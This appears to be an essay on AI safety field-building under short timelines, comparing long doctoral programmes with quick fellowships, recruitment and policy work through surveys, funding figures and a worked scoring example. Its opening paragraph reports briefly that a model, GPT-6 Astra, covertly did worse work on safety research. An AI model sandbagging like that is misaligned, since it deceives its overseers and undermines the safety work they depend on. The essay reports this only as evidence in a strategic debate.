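Some people have already concluded that the field needs no more technical researchers, or at least none doing speculative work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research and thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress, down from 40–50%. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on safety research, which supports that view.

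Another alignment researcher said they would stop if enough people they respected, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, thought alignment was solved. Neither is close to thinking so. The researcher would also have reason to stop once humans no longer had a comparative advantage over AI in safety work. People can have a comparative advantage at a task even if AI is better at it. If chips are scarce, and AI is 100 times better than people at safety research but 1,000 times better at designing chips, it may make sense to leave some safety research to people. That no longer makes sense if the AI would spend more time correcting a person's mistakes than doing the research itself.

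People should stop entering a field well before they should stop working in it. Someone who needs three years of training and wants at least three useful years afterwards has to start at least six years before AI overtakes human researchers. If that happens in 2031, they needed to start by 2025. Someone who needs one year of training and would settle for one useful year could start as late as 2029.

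None of this is a reason to leave AI safety altogether. Benjamin Todd, in an interview summarised by Qureshi, argues that AI risk is much broader than alignment and that people without technical skills can contribute in many ways. He also has a plan for moving into the field within months. One policy specialist has seen many people go from knowing very little about a narrow policy question to being top experts on it within 12 months, because some of these questions are so new that nobody has much of a head start. These arguments support switching careers quickly, but they give an 18-year-old little reason to begin a decade of preparation.

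### What has to be true for the graduates to matter

In the running example, the graduates' work after an early arrival was worth 4 units if takeoff was slow. That figure was based on the assumption that people would still be in control and that the graduates would be the ones doing the work. The table adds those conditions and gives an invented probability for each, assuming the conditions above it hold.

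| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence doesn't follow the first transformative system too quickly | 30% |
| People keep control of AI | 80% |
| Some of the work still needs a person | 60% |
| The programme's graduates get that work and do it better than whoever would otherwise have had it | 50% |

The chance that all four hold is about 7%. Under the forecast with a 10% chance of arrival after 2032, the graduates' later work adds 0.9 × 0.07 × 4, or about 0.3, to the programme's score. The score rises from 1.0 to 1.3 instead of 2.1, while the one-year project scores 3.5. Under the forecast with a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, the programme gains 0.2.

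The last condition is the hardest to defend. The work most likely to need a person will need someone with legal authority or a leader's trust, and a research degree provides neither. A centre could improve its students' chances by placing them in ministries and regulators while they study. But senior officials have often spent ten years in junior posts, and a student who starts in 2027 and graduates in 2033 will have spent very little time in one.

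## What the same people and money could do instead

Even if the six-year programme does some good when transformative AI arrives early, premise 4 could still be a reason to reject it, because other work might do more good. To test that premise, we need to compare the programme with the best work the same people would otherwise have done with the same money.

Work can go fairly well and still be a much worse use of people's time than the alternatives. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote in a reply on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) that mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering models) was probably "pretty bad" for AI safety overall because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. Many interpretability researchers would disagree, but they can't rebut this argument just by pointing to their findings.

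### What a student, a senior researcher and a funder give up

A student who starts a doctorate mostly gives up a few years of junior work. The field has many junior applicants and is short of senior people, so it may not lose much from the student's absence in those years, unless the student has an unusually good offer.

A senior researcher gives up far more. Someone who can already direct automated safety research might spend 2027 and 2028 hiring staff and negotiating with a university, and those could be the years when their judgement matters most.

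Money is no longer the main thing a large funder gives up when it makes a grant. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do this job and expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon, or roughly $17–33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that with so few grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to spend. A $10 million centre therefore takes up very little of such a funder's money. The funder gives up more in grantmakers' time, and more again if the centre hires its senior staff away from the funder's other grantees.

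According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff responded to shorter timelines by spending more time designing projects and finding founders for them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking, so they closed an open call for proposals to make time for it.

### The case for recruiting other people

In March 2026 Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient's capacity-building team, argued that field-building is massively underrated. The team uses "capacity-building" to mean increasing the talent that goes into preventing global catastrophes, and most of its work now concerns AI.

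Bergal starts with a multiplier argument. You could spend a little time on direct work, or use it to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. If you succeed, you almost double your lifetime impact. She notes that this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you.

Whether recruiting a friend is worthwhile also depends on how long the friend will be able to work. Suppose you spend the first three months of 2027 on recruitment, and your friend then needs a year of training. If AI takes over the work at the end of 2028, you have given up three months of your own work for nine months of your friend's, so you need at least a one in three chance that your friend would not have joined the field without you. If AI takes over the work at the end of 2034, a chance of about 4% is enough.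 If your friend needs a six-year doctorate instead of a year of training, they will still be studying at the end of 2028, so recruiting them gains nothing if AI takes over then. If it takes over at the end of 2034, you need a chance of about 14%.

Bergal's evidence that recruitment works comes from surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. The team asked people working on catastrophic risks, or who seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and policy organisations and promising people early in their careers. Each listed their four most important influences without seeing a list of options, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

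| Influence | Share of respondents who named it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 2% |

This is good evidence that many people in the field remember such programmes as important, but it doesn't show how many of them would have joined anyway. The survey left out people who attended the same groups and then went into banking, and a funder evaluating its own grants chose the respondents. One grantmaker Bergal quotes got into AI governance through a career grant and a fellowship, but would probably have entered the field anyway, but more slowly. Getting someone into the field two years sooner is worth a lot if transformative AI arrives in four years, though it adds less than a whole career.

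Bergal thinks many new hires at the larger safety organisations, including Apollo, METR, Epoch and Anthropic's safety teams, could instead found or help lead a top capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, and she thinks the gap has narrowed. In 2021 she judged capacity-building grants to be several times, perhaps ten times, as valuable as technical ones, but the technical opportunities have since become much better.

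Shlegeris broadly agreed but didn't know how many of those people had the ability. Shlegeris also admitted that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong. Another colleague thought the two kinds of work complement each other, and that researchers should spend more time on recruitment without leaving research. That seems more realistic for senior people, because their standing as researchers helps attract recruits.

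Founders Pledge, which advises donors, concludes that the field has built real capacity but still lacks the political and organisational infrastructure to use it well. Its example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, when dozens of safety and governance organisations each had to follow the news, decide whether to respond and write a response. They duplicated work and contradicted one another in public. Another hundred recruits wouldn't fix these problems and might make them worse.

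### Quick programmes and slow institutions

Bergal mostly recommends work that takes between a weekend and a few months, such as fellowships, workshops, courses and events. She says these can change people's careers even when they aren't exceptionally good. She doesn't argue for new doctoral programmes or university centres.

Short programmes can also start quickly. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme for people who want to found safety organisations. The organisers got funding, announced a programme they hadn't designed yet, and had 30 participants about a week later. Nobody knows yet whether any of the 30 will found anything useful, but the organisers will find out before a centre started at the same time could have hired its first professor.

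University groups are harder to classify because they are quick to start but slow to produce results. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's in machine learning and started a doctorate. He paused the doctorate, joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. The early encouragement took about eight years to lead to an organisation, while the fellowship took months.

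Anyone who expects transformative AI by 2029 should therefore cut the earliest stages of recruitment first. Forethought's low rating of student outreach under short timelines supports this. Bergal disagrees, and calls university groups and workshops for young people extremely neglected relative to what they have achieved. University groups came top in her survey, which supports her view of the past. But respondents in 2023 had had years to get from a first meeting to a job, which a student who attends a first meeting in 2027 may not have. MATS was also very new in 2023, so its 2% is weak evidence of its value now.

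If timelines are short, Bergal's case mainly supports the quick programmes that compete with a university centre for staff. Someone who could found a centre could probably run a fellowship instead and train several cohorts before the centre's first students would have graduated.

### Work that suits an early arrival

In a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens argues that more people should talk to policymakers and draft laws now. Much AI safety work, Dickens argues, is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, but forecasts gave a 25–75% chance of it within five to ten years. With enough time, Dickens would spend 10 or 20 years developing a field of AI policy, wait for a consensus and then campaign for it, but by then it would probably be too late.

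Few people do this work. Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates, and a quick estimate in the report puts spending on implementation at less than a tenth of spending on research. The surveyed leaders who met in February 2026 also wanted significantly more investment in advocacy and policy. Dickens spent only three months on the report and has no background in policy, but the numbers would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that few people do this work.

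Dickens could be right even if, as Ord suspects, people in AI safety are already betting on an early arrival. Ord is talking about what people are aiming for, and Dickens about when their work would be useful. A researcher may believe that AI will arrive in 2029, choose a topic with that in mind and still produce papers that nobody acts on until 2035.

Luke Muehlhauser, who has long worked on AI grants at Coefficient, writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the companies' own safety policies, came from dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years. He thinks public argument played a small part, though writing about AI risk had influenced many of those people long before. This is a good objection to relying on publicity and a weaker one to Dickens, whose main proposals are also quiet work with officials. But if that work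 takes years to succeed, someone needed to start training people for it well before the vote, which supports having done some field-building in the past.

### Where the trainees go

Field-building could also do harm by training people who then make AI more powerful. A safety fellowship that teaches someone to run experiments on language models gives them skills that AI companies want.

A fellowship can increase the danger from AI even if it lowers the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a fellowship sends 500 people into each. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which is one argument for the fellowship. But if 5% more capabilities researchers bring transformative AI forward by several months, and safety depends on serial work that extra people can't speed up, the world could be in more danger than before.

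The evidence on where trainees go is more reassuring. In an analysis of MATS alumni, 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Someone at MATS who tracked alumni careers has since given a less favourable ratio of eight in safety roles to one in capabilities. At that ratio, the fellowship does net harm only if the average capabilities recruit does more than eight times as much damage as the average safety recruit does good. The same person guesses that the damage is closer to a hundredth of the good. I think it is higher, but eight times as much seems implausible now that AI companies can hire from the whole of computer science and AI does a growing share of their research.

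These figures depend on who counts as a safety researcher. One critic argues that much alignment work makes current models reliable enough to deploy but doesn't help align a superintelligence. People doing that work would count as safety staff, yet they might speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell.

The figures also describe a ten-week fellowship that selects people for their interest in safety. A centre that trains general machine learning researchers should expect to lose more of them to capabilities work. A doctorate in machine learning is an excellent qualification for a capabilities job, and its holder chooses an employer years after a funder agreed to pay for the training.

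A broader criticism is that field-building may have done more harm than good so far if its results include DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which people worried about existential risk helped to found. Bergal replies that anyone who counts the companies must also count the movement that warned about the danger. Without that movement, she thinks, the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it plausible but not obvious that the net effect is negative. He thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and he judges it roughly by the jobs it leads people into. He sees it as a bad sign if those jobs reward people for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and a good sign if they reward people for helping others understand what is happening.

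A university centre could do well on Habryka's test, because its staff don't need an AI company's approval to publish. Whether it does depends on who funds it and where its graduates expect to work.

### How funders divide their bets

Coefficient Giving plans for more than one possible arrival date for transformative AI. Claire Zabel started its short-timelines team in 2025. The other AI teams hedge across dates, and each covers a theme, such as technical research or policy. The head of the programme thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

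This arrangement lets some people prepare for an early arrival while others continue slower work, but it doesn't show how much money goes to each. Bergal's team had 11 people in March, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That is a lot of field-building, but the team's largest grantees mostly run quick programmes.

Even Coefficient's large renewals are fairly short. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A six-year programme on similar terms would need at least one renewal, possibly from grantmakers with much shorter AI timelines than those who first approved it.

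Coefficient also says money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It expects a large increase in donations and wants organisations that can use the money. Much of it would come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

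The field's funding depends heavily on the companies it is supposed to watch. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to these companies and that other people should take the lead. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation provides most of Coefficient's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the stake is worth billions. But he has said publicly that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. His doubts don't remove the conflict of interest, which matters more for grants to campaigns against AI companies than for grants to most training programmes.

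The same dependence is a financial risk. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list written for a strategy summit in October, opens with the question of how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the large donors are heavily exposed to such a loss. Another comment suggested this might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

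That seems wrong for long-horizon work. A crash would probably delay transformative AI, and a university centre is most valuable if transformative AI arrives late. The centre's donors could therefore run out of money in the future it was meant for. A funder who wants a hedge should pay for all six years now, or at least keep the centre's money in something other than AI shares.

### When every argument favours the same plan

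Defenders of long-horizon field-building can appeal to the chance that transformative AI arrives late, credibility with governments, research norms, unfinished agendas, the need for human judges, and the work that remains after transformative AI. These arguments all support what many field-builders were already doing when they expected AI in 2045, which should make us suspicious of them.

Gregory Lewis described the problem in 2016 as "suspicious convergence". He imagined someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts and, when asked about human welfare, argues that it is the best way to improve that too. Giving to the opera might improve welfare somewhat, but the best option by one standard is rarely the best by a quite different one, even when the two are related. It is more likely that the speaker wanted to defend the opera. Likewise, the best plan if transformative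 AI is 20 years away is unlikely to be the best plan if it is three years away.

Jobs and money make this worse. Bergal works in capacity-building, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to become grantmakers. Paid work is also hard to stop, especially if only the people doing it have the expertise to judge it. Opponents of slow work can have the same problem, since short timelines can be convenient too.

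None of this makes the arguments false. Field-builders can check whether they are using their forecasts, and one test is to ask what they have changed. If their plan would be the same under any forecast, they probably aren't using it. Someone whose median forecast for transformative AI moved from 2045 to 2029 should be able to name programmes they have cut, shortened or redesigned. The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowship, Coefficient closed an open call, and Bergal lowered her estimate of how far capacity-building outperforms technical grants.

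It also helps to rank the alternatives before hearing the case for the favourite, ideally with someone who would gain nothing from the result, and to check whether several arguments rest on the same assumption. The arguments about credibility, norms and human judges all depend on a centre being able to attract excellent people quickly, so if it can't, all three fail.

### The example with a partial payoff

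Someone could make the same mistake in the running example by adding up the invented values of all the partial benefits so far. Under the forecast with an 80% chance of early arrival, that would raise the programme's score from 1.0 to about 4.1, above the one-year project's 3.5. But to achieve that total, the same few people would have to advise a ministry, improve the conferences, write an agenda in agent foundations and train students, all before transformative AI arrived.

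Suppose instead that the programme has a single value, after subtracting any overlap, if AI arrives before the programme ends. Its score is then 10 times the chance that AI arrives after 2032, plus that value times the chance that it arrives earlier.

| Programme's value if AI arrives first | 50 / 20 / 30% forecast | 80 / 10 / 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
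| *One-year project, for comparison* | 2.7 | 3.5 |

With a partial payoff of 2, the programme easily beats the project under the first forecast but loses under the second. To break even under the second, it would need a payoff of about 2.8, more than a quarter of its full value, when it might have run for only a year or two. A payoff of 1 matches the guess that short timelines make slow theoretical research about ten times less useful.

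The first column also isn't enough to decide whether to start now. A team that can do the project first and begin the programme in 2029 scores at least 5.1, compared with at most 5.0 if it starts the programme immediately and does short projects afterwards. The difference is tiny, so a professor being unavailable in 2029 would be enough reason to start now.

If the one-year project is a fellowship and Bergal is right that such work is underrated, its score should be higher. A 20% increase would raise the score to 4.2 under the second forecast, and the programme would then need a partial payoff of nearly 3.6.

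The project's score also depends on who does it. If a student's project would be worth half as much, it scores about 1.8 under the second forecast, slightly less than the programme with a partial payoff of 1. If a senior researcher's project would be worth twice as much, it scores 5.4 under the first forecast and 7.0 under the second, so the researcher should turn the programme down in both cases.
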